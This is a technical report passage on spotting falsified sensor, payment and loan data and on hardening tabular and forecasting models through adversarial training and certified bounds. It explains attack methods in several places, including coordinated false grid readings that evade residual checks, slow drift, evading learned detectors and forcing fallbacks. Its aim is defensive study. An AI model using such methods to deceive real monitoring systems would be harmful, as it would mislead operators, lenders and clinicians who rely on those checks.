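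These rules miss any false value that a real record could contain. A zero from a covered rain gauge would pass, and so would the suspect reading of 21.9°C in Paris. Clipping extreme values failed in *FraudBench* for the same reason.

Tighter limits would catch more false values but also reject real extremes, which often matter most. Synoptic Data, a weather-data company, has a test that flags readings near the historical extremes, but leaves it out of its default checks so that it never automatically removes record-breaking readings.

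Clerks who copy paper forms into a computer can also type each one twice and compare the results. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which examined four drug trials, describes this as far better than visual checking at reducing errors. Double entry requires twice as much typing, and it doesn't catch a lie on the original form.

### Proof of origin

A digital signature shows which device sent a reading and that nobody has changed it since. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the reading, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. If an intruder changes a glucose reading from 90 to 220 on its way to the server, the check fails. The signed message also needs a time or serial number, or the intruder could record a genuine message and send it again.

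An operator can also make a log tamper-evident by including in each entry a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters Monday's reading on Friday, the fingerprint calculated from Monday's entry no longer matches the one stored in Tuesday's. An intruder could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the operator should regularly sign the latest one or store a copy elsewhere.

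The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends digital signatures, records of where data came from, and trusted infrastructure for AI systems. *AI Data Security*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, presents the same joint guidance and applies it to data used in operation as well as in training. Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* adds that the guidance calls for checksums and hashes whenever data are stored or moved. A checksum alone mainly protects against accidents, because someone who can change the data can often replace the checksum too.

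A valid signature does not show that a reading is true. A heated thermometer still signs its false reading, and an employer who conspires with a borrower can sign a false payslip. Signatures would not have prevented the covering of the Colorado gauges or the suspected tampering in Paris. They are most useful when many parties handle the data, as when a broker submits a loan application with a bank's record of the applicant's income.

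The main drawback is having to manage the keys. Every device needs its own, and someone has to replace keys that expire or leak. If a meter's key expires, the system rejects its readings even if they are accurate.

### Independent sources

Suppose five nearby weather stations report 15.1, 15.3, 14.9, 15.2 and 19.8°C. Their mean is 16.06°C, and their median, the middle value, is 15.2°C. If an attacker raised the last reading to 50°C, the mean would rise to 22.1°C but the median would stay at 15.2°C.

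An attacker who controls two of the five stations can raise the median only as far as the highest genuine reading. With three stations, the attacker can set it to any value. The stations must also be independent. If all five send their readings through one server, an intruder on that server can change every reading. Similarly, a payslip supplied by the applicant is weak evidence of the applicant's stated income, because the applicant controls both.

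Taking the median can also discard a real local event. NOAA's *Quality Control*, a training text, gives the example of a thermometer over asphalt, which reads too warm on a sunny day compared with thermometers over grass. Rain is even harder to check this way, because a thunderstorm can soak one gauge and miss the next.

NOAA's own, more elaborate comparison of neighbouring stations estimates a station's reading from the nearest station in each of eight directions. If the actual reading differs too much from the estimate, the software repeats the estimate, leaving out one neighbour at a time. If leaving out a particular neighbour restores agreement, the station passes and the software treats that neighbour as suspect. If no single omission restores agreement, the station fails.

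This procedure handles one bad neighbour well, but two can defeat a simple version of it. Suppose a genuine station and two of its neighbours read 15°C, while its other two neighbours falsely read 20°C. The software compares the station with the plain average of its four neighbours and allows a difference of 1°C. That average is 17.5°C, and leaving out one false reading lowers it only to 16.7°C, so the genuine station fails. The other four stations fail the same check, so the system loses all five readings even though it accepted no false ones. The median of all five readings would still be 15°C. NOAA's method would be harder to defeat because it also uses the previous hour's analysis and allows for distance.

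Another NOAA rule has a similar weakness. A station that fails any check 75% of the time in a week is excluded until its failure rate drops below 25%. This protects forecasts from broken instruments, but someone who made a station fail every check for a week could keep its accurate readings out for more than five days afterwards.

Neighbour checks must also wait until enough stations have reported, while a check on a single station can run at once, according to NORDKLIM, a programme of the Nordic weather services. A service can avoid the wait by comparing a station's reading with a forecast.

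### Combining different kinds of data

Readings of different kinds can be harder to falsify together than several readings of the same kind. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether network traffic helps to reveal false meter readings. The traffic data recorded which devices communicated, how often and with what type of message, but not the values they sent.

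Researchers trained a detector on a simulated 14-bus grid, using network traffic, the residuals of the meter readings, or both. They tested it against three types of attack. The first disturbed the traffic but left the readings consistent. The second changed readings without knowledge of the grid. In the third, the attacker knew the grid and coordinated the changes to the readings. The table shows the share of each type that the detector caught.

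| Data used | Disturbed traffic | Crude false readings | Coordinated false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

The detector also flagged about 6% of normal data, so a figure of 6% or 7% is no better than chance. Combining the data caught both of the simpler attacks but not the coordinated one. That attack leaves no trace in the traffic or the residuals, so no detector limited to those data could catch it.

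An attacker who knew only part of the grid was the easiest to catch, because such an attacker makes large changes that are not quite consistent with each other. The residuals look normal again only when the attacker knows nearly the whole grid.

Real traffic from grid-control equipment gave a similar result. The detector caught 98% of the two-minute periods in which an attacker blocked reports and 87% of those in which the attacker replayed old messages, but only 11% of those in which the attacker changed values. It raised about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift, which Hoque and colleagues warn could lead operators to stop paying attention.

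Hoque and colleagues did not have real traffic and a real grid layout from the same system. The 14-bus test used simulated traffic, so its perfect scores against disturbed traffic are weak evidence of performance on a working network.

### Consistency over time

A sudden jump is suspicious even when the new value is normal. NOAA's limit for temperature change is 19°C an hour. The temperature in Paris rose by 5°C in 12 minutes, a rate of 25°C an hour, so software that calculated the rate over those 12 minutes would have caught the jump. But software that compared readings an hour apart would have found a change of about 5°C at most and passed it.

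An attacker can avoid such limits by changing the data slowly. Hoque and colleagues compared two tests for detecting this on simulated grids, where they used coordinated false readings to gradually shift one estimated voltage angle without changing the residuals. The trend test predicts the next value from recent ones and adds up the prediction errors. The pattern test learns which combinations of voltages are normal and measures how far the current combination is from them.

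| Shift per time step | Trend test, 14 buses | Pattern test, 14 buses | Trend test, 118 buses | Pattern test, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The trend test misses slow shifts because its predictions start to follow the false data. The pattern test depends on the total size of the shift, not its speed. It works because voltages across a grid tend to rise and fall together as demand changes. On the smaller grid, six numbers were enough to describe the normal variation in 27 state variables.

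The slow attacks also caused smaller errors. At 0.02° per step, the shift on the smaller grid had reached only about 0.46° when the test ended. An attacker who wanted a larger error would have to continue longer, which would give the pattern test more to detect.

Combining the two tests did not always help. In the hardest case, on the larger grid, the combination caught 40% of the attacks, while the pattern test alone caught 48%. Each test was set to give a false alarm in about 5% of normal runs, so the combination needed stricter limits to stay at that rate.

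The pattern test needs a trustworthy record of normal operation, and an unusual but genuine event could trigger it. An attacker could also evade it by falsifying readings at many buses so that together they look normal, an attack Hoque and colleagues did not test. They calculated that when an attacker shifts a single variable, on average 88% of the squared size of the change falls outside the normal pattern, so hiding the shift would require changing many other variables too.

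### Learned anomaly detectors

A learned detector can find odd combinations that nobody thought to write a rule for, but when attacks are rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose 100 of a million readings are falsified, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The table shows how this share changes with the false-alarm rate.

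| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only one in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be right. Axelsson expected that a security officer who mostly saw false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

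Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce the number of alarms. If their mistakes were independent, two detectors like the one above would raise about 100 false alarms and catch 81 of the 100 false readings. But a storm or an unusual customer may trigger false alarms in both. Grouping alarms by sensor or applicant also helps, since a tampered thermometer may produce hundreds of false readings that need only one investigation.

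Published accuracy figures can make a detector look better than it is. Hoque and colleagues trained one on half-second samples of grid data. When they shuffled the samples before splitting them into training and test sets, the average F1 score was 0.96. Neighbouring samples are nearly identical, so shuffling put close copies of the test samples in the training set. Training on earlier samples and testing on later ones reduced the average to 0.88, and one such split gave 0.80. Even those figures may be too high, because the researchers had recorded each type of attack in a separate session and the detector may have learned to recognise the sessions instead of the attacks.

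An attacker can also try to mislead the detector, because it is a model too. ROAST's tests didn't include such an attacker, but Hoque and colleagues' tests on the 14-bus grid did. The attacker searched for false readings that obeyed the physical rules and looked normal to the detector, which reduced the share of false readings the detector caught to 26%.

### Checks on the output

The remaining checks test how the estimate depends on its inputs. One is to rerun the model with each source left out in turn. Suppose a utility uses the mean temperature from the five stations above to forecast heating demand, which it puts at 9,000 MW at 15°C, less 200 MW for each degree warmer.

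| Stations used | Mean temperature | Forecast demand | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 16.06°C | 8,788 MW | – |
| Without 14.9 | 16.35°C | 8,730 MW | −58 MW |
| Without 15.1 | 16.30°C | 8,740 MW | −48 MW |
| Without 15.2 | 16.28°C | 8,745 MW | −43 MW |
| Without 15.3 | 16.25°C | 8,750 MW | −38 MW |
| Without 19.8 | 15.13°C | 8,975 MW | +187 MW |

The forecast depends much more on the false station than on the others, so the operator knows to verify that station's reading before relying on the result. This dependence doesn't prove that the reading is wrong, since the only station near a storm should also have a large effect on the forecast.

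Two false stations can partly hide each other when the system leaves out one station at a time. If the fourth station also read 19.8, leaving out either false station would change the forecast by 141 MW, while leaving out a genuine one could change it by up to 104 MW. Leaving out both false stations would change it by 376 MW, but the number of pairs to test grows quickly, from 10 with five sources to 4,950 with 100 satellites.

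A second model can reveal false data if it uses different inputs. A lender could compare a score based on the application form with one based on the applicant's bank transactions. Two models that use the same form may both be wrong, as may two weather models that start from the same altered data. The second model costs money to build and maintain, and someone will also have to investigate disagreements that false data didn't cause.

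A system can also report the range of estimates that plausible input errors would produce. Suppose an applicant's estimated risk is 7%, just under the lender's 8% threshold, and each $10,000 of income lowers the log-odds by 0.3. If applicants in similar cases overstate their income by up to $10,000, the true risk could be as high as 9.2%. The range crosses the threshold, so the lender should verify the income before approving the loan. For an applicant with an estimated risk of 4%, the upper end is only 5.3%, so the decision would not change.

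This directs expensive checks to cases where they could change the decision. When several inputs may be false, the lender should calculate the range assuming that every error is in the harmful direction, not that errors are random. The range doesn't protect against an applicant who lies by more than the lender thought plausible.

### How well do people notice false data?

Many systems send doubtful cases to a person. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, studied this at a large online merchant. A model automatically approved 82.1% of payments and declined 3.2%, and analysts reviewed those with scores in between. In each set-up of the experiment, three professional analysts judged 500 past payments, about 15% of which were fraudulent.

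| Result | Payment details only | Details and model score |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Genuine payments judged fraudulent | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Payments sent to a senior analyst | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Average time per payment | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |

The analysts missed about half of the frauds in both set-ups. The score made them faster and less likely to ask for help. This is useful when the score is right but could be dangerous when an attacker has lowered it. The experiment did not test false scores. Explanations of the score made the analysts slower and more confident, but no more accurate.

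If an attacker lowers the score far enough, the system approves the payment without human review. The merchant could also send analysts a small random sample of approved payments, but reviewing the 10,089 alarms in the earlier example would already take about 143 hours at 51 seconds each.

In *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2021), 20 intensive-care nurses looked after actors playing patients. The researchers falsified the monitors to show dangerously low blood pressure, while the patients said they felt well. The researchers falsified one patient's monitor, then a second and a third, and none of the nurses rejected the readings. When all six monitors on the ward showed the same emergency, 12 nurses concluded that the equipment was wrong. Four others stopped acting, and four gave treatment that would have harmed a real patient.

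The nurses who recognised the problem were more likely to use instruments outside the monitoring system, such as a manual blood-pressure cuff. A colleague who knew about the experiment also gave them hints. An attacker who altered only one monitor would have given the nurses much less reason to suspect a problem.

People also struggle to spot false data when they know that some are present. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, asked four radiologists to pick out AI-generated chest X-rays. The radiologists recognised 45% of the generated images and wrongly doubted 7.6% of the real ones. When the AI had started from a real X-ray, they recognised only 34%. They did better when they compared an image they had missed with a real one, but some improvement was inevitable because a guess between two images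 is right half the time. Wang and colleagues recommend labelling synthetic images and tracking where images came from.

These experiments involved frauds, monitors and whole images rather than loan records with a few computed changes. For tabular data, *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) found that it is hard to keep the changes made by current attacks unnoticeable. That is encouraging, but a loan officer would still need time and a reason to look closely.

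Human overrides can also create a weakness. NOAA keeps a list of stations whose readings count as good whatever the automatic checks find, and another of stations whose readings count as bad. The lists help when an expert knows that a strange reading is real. But if someone tampers with a station on the "good" list, its false readings will count as good too.

### What to do when a check fails

What the system should do in the meantime depends on how quickly the true value can change. NOAA labels a doubtful reading instead of deleting it, so users can see which level of checks it passed and decide whether to use it. An automatic system's designers have to make that decision in advance.

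When a check fails, the system can keep using the last trusted value. This works for a few minutes with a slowly changing quantity, but the value needs an expiry time. If a patient's glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it drops from 120 to 60 in half an hour, while an app holding the last value still treats it as 120.

When a check fails, the system can widen its stated uncertainty. Suppose a grid operator's demand forecast normally has a standard error of 100 MW, and the operator keeps twice that in reserve. If losing a group of thermometers raises the error to 300 MW, the reserve should rise from 200 to 600 MW. The extra reserve costs money, but the operator can keep working. The wider range has to reach whoever decides how much reserve to hold, because recording it in a database doesn't add any generation.

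When a check fails, the system can withhold its estimate. A lender can usually wait a day for a corrected application, but a hospital must still assess a patient whose risk score is missing. Staff need to know that a missing score does not mean low risk.

When a check fails, the system can switch to a simpler model that does not use the suspect data. The simpler model will usually be less accurate, and it helps only if its inputs are sound. GlucOS's simple model, for instance, relies on the same glucose sensor as its predictive one. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a December 2025 guide for industries such as power and water, lists bypassed safety processes among the risks of adding AI. A plant should therefore keep its existing safety limits in force whichever model is running.

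Finally, it can send the case to a person. Hoque and colleagues found that the 20% of samples on which their detector had the lowest confidence included 88% of its errors. That figure is probably too optimistic, because it comes from shuffled data. Sending cases to a person also could not help with the coordinated attack, since false readings that look exactly like normal ones would not lower the detector's confidence.

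### When the attacker wants the check to fail

An attacker can trigger the fallback on purpose. Suppose a lender's model can't score applications with a blank field, and the lender approves those applications if the applicant's income is above $50,000. An applicant who earns more than that but has a 12% risk would normally be rejected, because the threshold is 8%, but could get the loan by leaving a field blank. Similarly, someone who sells reserve power could profit by making thermometers look unreliable if the grid operator responds by buying more reserve.

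In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) tested how 30 airline pilots responded to repeated false alarms in a flight simulator. When a false ground-collision alarm sounded during landing, 20 abandoned the landing, which is the safe response but causes delay and uses fuel. On the second attempt, 11 of those 20 switched the warning system off.

False warnings about other aircraft had a similar effect. Twenty-six pilots reduced the system's alert level after an average of four or five false instructions to climb or descend, and 11 of them eventually put it on standby. The attack had led pilots to disable a real protection themselves. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks and flew without a normal co-pilot, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a real cockpit.

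A third test falsified the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Twenty-six pilots abandoned their first attempt, and most then switched to another method, such as satellite navigation or looking at the runway. This worked because the other methods did not depend on the false signal. Smith and colleagues point out that an attacker might deliberately push pilots towards a method that is also under attack.

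Human review can fail when there are too many cases. If a senior analyst needs ten minutes for each case, ten analysts can handle 480 cases in an eight-hour day. An attacker who submits 5,000 odd-looking applications would create more than ten days' work, and a manager might then approve the backlog automatically. Limiting how many cases one source can send to review would help, and so would reserving some analysts for cases from other sources.

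A lender can remove much of the incentive to manipulate an application by making sure that failing a check never leaves the applicant better off than passing it. It could refuse to lend until it has verified any missing field, but it would also need a quick way for honest applicants to correct mistakes. In a hospital or on a power grid, refusing to act can do harm, so operators need to test the fallback against an attacker who keeps the system in it for hours or days.

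## Can a model be trained or proved to resist altered inputs, and how is that tested?

False data that pass every check still reach the model, so it matters how far they can move its estimate. Training a model on altered records often makes it much harder to mislead, but doesn't guarantee that it will resist an attack. Developers can also prove that no change below a stated size will alter a model's answer, but so far these proofs cover only small changes.

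### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the smallest average loss on true records. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the smallest average loss after an attacker has done the worst possible damage to each record:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here Δ is the set of permitted perturbations, J the loss and y the correct answer. The software takes a batch of records and attacks the current model, often with PGD, to find a damaging version of each record. It keeps the correct answers, so an altered bad loan still counts as bad, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered records. Then it attacks the adjusted model with another batch, because perturbations that caused errors with the old parameters may not cause them with the new ones. PGD only approximates the worst case,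 so a stronger attack may still succeed after training.

A lender's model might score a loan as w₁ times an income signal plus w₂ times a debt signal, and flag the loan as risky when the score is above zero. One bad borrower has an income signal of 0.5 and a debt signal of 1. The borrower can lower the income signal by 1 by overstating income, but cannot change the debt signal, which comes from a credit bureau. The table compares two choices of weights, using the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−score)).

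| Weights (income, debt) | Score on true data | Loss on true data | Score after the lie | Loss after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.0 | 0.69 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.7 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training would select the first set of weights and adversarial training the second, which relies less on income, the field the borrower can falsify. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on true data, because income helps to predict default among honest applicants.

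### Choosing which changes to train against

The model isn't trained to resist possible attacks that Δ leaves out, and if Δ includes changes nobody can make, the model learns to ignore useful information for no benefit.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) argues that attacks should be limited by the attacker's cost rather than the size of the change. A fraudster who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 makes a large change to the record, but the attack still matters if the payment goes through. The paper replaces the usual limit on size, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with a limit on cost, c(x, x′) ≤ ε, where c adds up the cost of changing each field of the original record x to produce the altered record x′.

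One test of adversarial training used the IEEE-CIS payments data and let the attacker change the card type, email domain and device type. Without a defence, attackers could turn nearly all the test examples into successful attacks on a neural network, with an average profit of $125. Adversarial training stopped most attacks that cost less than the budget used in training, but accuracy fell as that budget rose.

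| Attacker's budget in training | Accuracy on unaltered data |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 77% |
| $1 | 73% |
| $3 | 72% |
| $10 | 69% |
| $30 | 66% |

A much cruder defence is to delete the three fields, which makes these attacks impossible. A model without those fields was right 68.5% of the time, so training against a $30 budget was worse than deleting them, and training against a $10 budget was barely better. On a dataset of Twitter accounts, deleting the fields that bots could manipulate reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Developers should try deletion first, but it works badly when attackers can change most of the data. On a set of home-loan applications where 28 of the 33 fields could be changed, deleting those 28 reduced accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%.

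A single budget for every record also doesn't reflect how much an attacker stands to gain from each one. A criminal might spend $150 to get a $2,000 payment approved but not a $50 one. Kireev and colleagues therefore gave each record its own budget, equal to the gain from a successful attack minus the smallest profit the attacker would accept. On the home loans, setting that profit at $1 million concentrated the protection on the largest loans. This cut the attackers' success rate by 40% and left accuracy at 68%.

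Training on the same loans with an equal budget of $4,000 for each reduced accuracy to 63%, and some attackers then made a higher average profit than before. That average covers only successful attacks, so it can rise because attacks with small profits now fail, and the attackers' total profit may have fallen. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that their defences depend on estimating the attacker's costs and gains correctly.

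### Carrying a change through to derived features

A fraudster can directly change the amount of a payment, but not the features that a bank calculates from many payments. If a model uses the number of payments made with a card in the past 24 hours, changing that number from 5 to 12 means moving seven other payments into that period. An attack that alters only the count may produce an input that matches no real payment history.

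In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) change the raw payment first and then update everything that depends on it. If a card's payments in the past hour total 1,200 and the fraudster cuts the latest from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. If the fraudster switches to another stolen card, the count of recent payments goes back to 1. Recalculating every feature after a change to the payment's time would take too long, so the software estimates some of them, using average values for busy merchants and small prediction models for individual cards.

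The researchers, most of them at the fraud-detection firm Feedzai, tested the method on about 34 million real online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. They interviewed fraud experts and gave each change a cost out of 100: 3 for disguising the network connection, up to 26 for changing the amount, and 49 for a completely new card. Because the model was tree-based, they found attacks by search instead of using gradients.

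Moderate attacks reduced the undefended model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive reduced it to random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%, measured over the range where the model wrongly flags at most 1% of genuine payments. The undefended model scored 0.42 out of 1 in that range, so the trained model would score about 0.39 or 0.40. That loss is modest if attacks are common, but a bank that rarely faces them would miss more ordinary fraud in exchange for protection it seldom needs.

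### Some models learn to resist and others collapse

In *TabularBench* (2024), Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy tested more than 200 neural networks for tabular data against the Constrained Adaptive Attack described earlier, which produces only valid records. The table gives their results for Lending Club loans.

| Network | Ordinary training: unaltered / attacked | Adversarial training: unaltered / attacked |
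|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% / 7.9% | 73.9% / 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% / 0.0% | 69.5% / 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% / 2.4% | 65.5% / 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% / 53.6% | 15.6% / 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Adversarial training greatly improved the first two networks' results, did little for the third and made the last two much worse. The paper calls these figures accuracy, but they appear to be the share of bad loans that each network flagged, because a later study of the same networks gives nearly identical figures under that description. TabNet therefore seems to have ended up approving every bad loan. The measure also doesn't count good borrowers who are wrongly flagged. A network can catch more bad loans by flagging more borrowers of every kind, so TabTransformer's rise from 69.5% to 73.9% doesn't prove that it became more resistant without wrongly flagging more good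 borrowers.

Adding synthetic records to the training data often helped. The simplest method, which makes a new record by mixing the fields of two real ones from the same class, was among the best. On phishing pages, at ten times the usual perturbation budget, a TabNet network fell to 0% with adversarial training alone but stayed above 40% when it also learned from synthetic records. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks adapted to each defence.

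### Models that learn from examples in their input

Developers train a tabular foundation model once, on synthetic tables. A lender then supplies up to about 10,000 past loans with known outcomes alongside each new application. The model infers the pattern from these examples, called its context, without further training.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) used the same constrained attack on two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. They also tried a defence that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and replaces examples in its context with altered versions that keep their correct labels. The table shows the share of positive cases, such as bad loans, that each model identified.

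| Task and model | Unaltered data | Attacked | Attacked, with altered context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 41.2% |
| Loans, TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 39.6% |
| Phishing, TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 25.2% | 69.4% |
| Phishing, TabICL | 96.7% | 20.2% | 75.6% |
| Intensive care, TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 30.8% | 51.5% |
| Intensive care, TabICL | 75.5% | 30.5% | 54.7% |

The defence reduced overall accuracy on unaltered data by at most 2.1 percentage points, and by less than one point on loans. Conventional adversarial training, which adjusts the model's parameters, raised TabPFNv2's result on attacked loans only from 9.0% to 12.0%. This small gain fits how these models work, since most of their information about a task comes from the context.

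An adversarially trained TabTransformer was the best specialised network on the loan data, at 69.9%, and neither model matched it even with the defence. The paper's introduction instead lists STG as the best, at 81.5%, but the paper's results show 13.4% for STG.

### Forecasters and the alarms around them

An attacker who alters sensor data may be limited by the need to avoid setting off an alarm rather than by cost. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, trained a forecaster called Spacetime against attacks of any size that would not trigger an anomaly detector. Spacetime is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of past readings and updates it with each new one. It predicted one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours.

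They compared two detectors with a conventional limit on the size of the perturbation. Errors are in the dataset's units.

| Limit on the attacker | Error on unaltered data | Size of the attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector | 46.4 | 634 | 225 |
| Detector based on forecast errors | 46.2 | 236 | 108 |
| Fixed size | 46.4 | 397 | 154 |

Adversarial training did not harm ordinary forecasts, which had an average error of 48.2 beforehand. Anand and Pappas conclude that the learned detector gives the most robust model, because attacks caused about 10% less error relative to their size than under the fixed limit. But the error itself matters more to an operator, and it was more than twice as large with the learned detector as with the simpler one. The simpler detector also raised only two or three false alarms a year, compared with four or five a month with the learned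 one, so on these figures it gave better protection.

The paper has no comparable result for an undefended forecaster on this dataset. On three other series, adversarial training reduced the error under attack by 3% to 16%. The largest improvement was for river flow, where the error on unaltered data fell even more. The attack added 1.4 to the error before adversarial training and 2.8 afterwards, so the model became more accurate but not more resistant to attack.

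Anand and Pappas also designed an attack that does not need the model. It multiplies all the recent readings by one factor, and because Spacetime behaves almost linearly, its forecast changes by about the same factor. A short formula gives a factor that does not trigger the alarm. On a series of US births, the attack raised the average error from 379 to 922, while PGD had hardly any effect. But the formula uses the true future values, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

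### Making the members of an ensemble differ

Averaging several networks gives little protection if the same perturbation fools them all. In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) tried to give the networks different weaknesses. They penalised networks whose internal features could predict one another's, and fed each network different frequency bands of the heart signal. The penalty added about ten minutes to roughly six hours of training per network, and using different frequency bands added almost no time.

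The table gives results for single-lead recordings under a strong PGD attack. The last column shows how often the ensemble was either right and confident or wrong and unsure, averaged over confidence thresholds.

| Ensemble | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Confidence score, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 2.8% | 17.5% |
| Different features and frequencies | 85.6% | 5.6% | 67.7% |
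| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 53.3% | 57.2% |

Making the networks differ hardly improved their diagnoses under attack, but the ensemble was much better at flagging diagnoses that might be wrong, which is useful if a doctor reviews those cases. When nearly every answer is wrong, an ensemble can get a high confidence score by always being unsure, and one that did so would have scored about 94% under this attack. But the tested ensemble also scored 81% on unaltered recordings, so it was not unsure about every recording. An attacker who also tried to make the networks give the same wrong diagnosis might remove much of the benefit.

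Adversarial training kept more diagnoses correct here, but on a harder task with 12 leads and nine diagnoses, it lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings from 80.3% to 58.4%. The ensemble of differing networks stayed at 80.3%.

### Proving a bound for decision trees

Certified robustness means proving that no attack within a stated limit on input changes can succeed, rather than searching for attacks. For a decision tree, the software works out which final groups, or leaves, a record could reach if each field took any value in its permitted range. The lowest and highest scores among those leaves are the exact bounds on that tree's score.

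A model such as XGBoost adds up the scores of many decision trees, and adding up each tree's worst-case score can overstate how much an altered input could change the total. Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose total is above zero, and an applicant could claim any income from $48,000 to $58,000.

| Claimed income | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $50,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
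| $50,000 to $55,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Above $55,000 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The lowest scores are 0.1 for the first tree and −0.2 for the second. They add up to −0.1, so this simple bound can't rule out a wrong approval. But no applicant can get both scores, because the first requires an income below $50,000 and the second requires one above $55,000. The lowest total anyone can get is 0.3, so the refusal is safe. Exact methods check which leaves can occur together, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

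A similar calculation is possible for neural networks. The software passes a range of inputs through each layer and widens the range to cover every possible result. This method requires changes to training and becomes impractical for large networks, according to the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025).

### Proving a bound with random noise

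Randomised smoothing works with almost any model, including tree-based models. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. Random noise is useless for finding attacks, but it helps here because a small change to the input barely changes the collection of noisy copies.

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the copies give the top answer, then a perturbation of overall size r cannot reduce that fraction below

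Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The top answer keeps its majority while this is above one half, so the certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p). With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.9, it is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The true value of p is unknown, so the software has to use a cautious estimate. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, a developer can be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.56.

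On the Lending Club incomes discussed earlier, one standard deviation is about $62,000, so a radius of 0.64 would cover an income misstated by up to about $40,000 if nothing else changed. But the model would have to assess each applicant with random errors of typically $31,000 added to the income. A lender could add noise only to the fields that applicants can falsify and leave the rest exact.

Smoothing can also protect a numerical score. For a threshold τ, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the radius as

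r = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

If an applicant's smoothed default risk is 20% and the lender refuses anyone above 8%, noise of 0.5 gives a radius of about 0.28, which would cover an income overstated by roughly $17,000.

### Recent certificates for records and forecasts

Most loan records mix numbers with categories, and separate certificates for the two don't cover changes to both at once. A refusal may hold if the applicant misstates income by up to $20,000, and may hold if the applicant gives a false job category, yet fail if the applicant does both. Delattre and colleagues solve this with one joint calculation. For each permitted change of category, they find how far the numbers could move without changing the answer, and they keep the smallest distance. They tested the method mainly on filters for text and images, but also applied it to a tabular dataset.

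Simpler methods have a gap when fields take only two values. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies resistance to changes of up to 0.15, while flipping a yes-or-no field changes it by 1. The paper calls its certificate conservative because no attacker within the limit could flip such a field, but the certificate does not cover a real attacker who can. The paper's main method adds different amounts of noise to different fields, which had no consistent advantage over equal noise on two tree-based models, XGBoost and LightGBM.

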